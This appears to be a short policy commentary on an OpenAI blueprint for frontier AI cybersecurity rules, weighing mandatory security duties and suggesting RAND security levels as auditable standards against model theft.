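On 21 October 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for cybersecurity policy, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It argues that governments should require frontier model developers, companies that host models or build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. It cites the July incident as a reason for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry.

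The blueprint is the second part of a series. OpenAI wants common transparency and accountability rules for frontier developers, public bodies that can evaluate models before release, and support for independent assessments. It also argues that policymakers should agree on safeguards now and strengthen them as AI improves, instead of waiting for perfect rules.

Mandatory security rules would go further than California's law, which sets no minimum level of security. They would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, which would reduce the commercial disadvantage of being careful. OpenAI would clearly benefit from this, but it is also a good argument for the rules.

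A duty to "secure the systems they control" would be hard to enforce on its own, because after a theft a regulator would have to decide whether the company should have been able to stop that particular thief. Lawmakers could instead name in advance the attackers that each class of model must withstand, and RAND's levels offer a starting point. They might require SL3 for a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, and stronger security for one that can break into well-defended systems by itself. They would first have to turn the levels into rules that an auditor could apply, because RAND said its measures were not a complete standard or a compliance regime.
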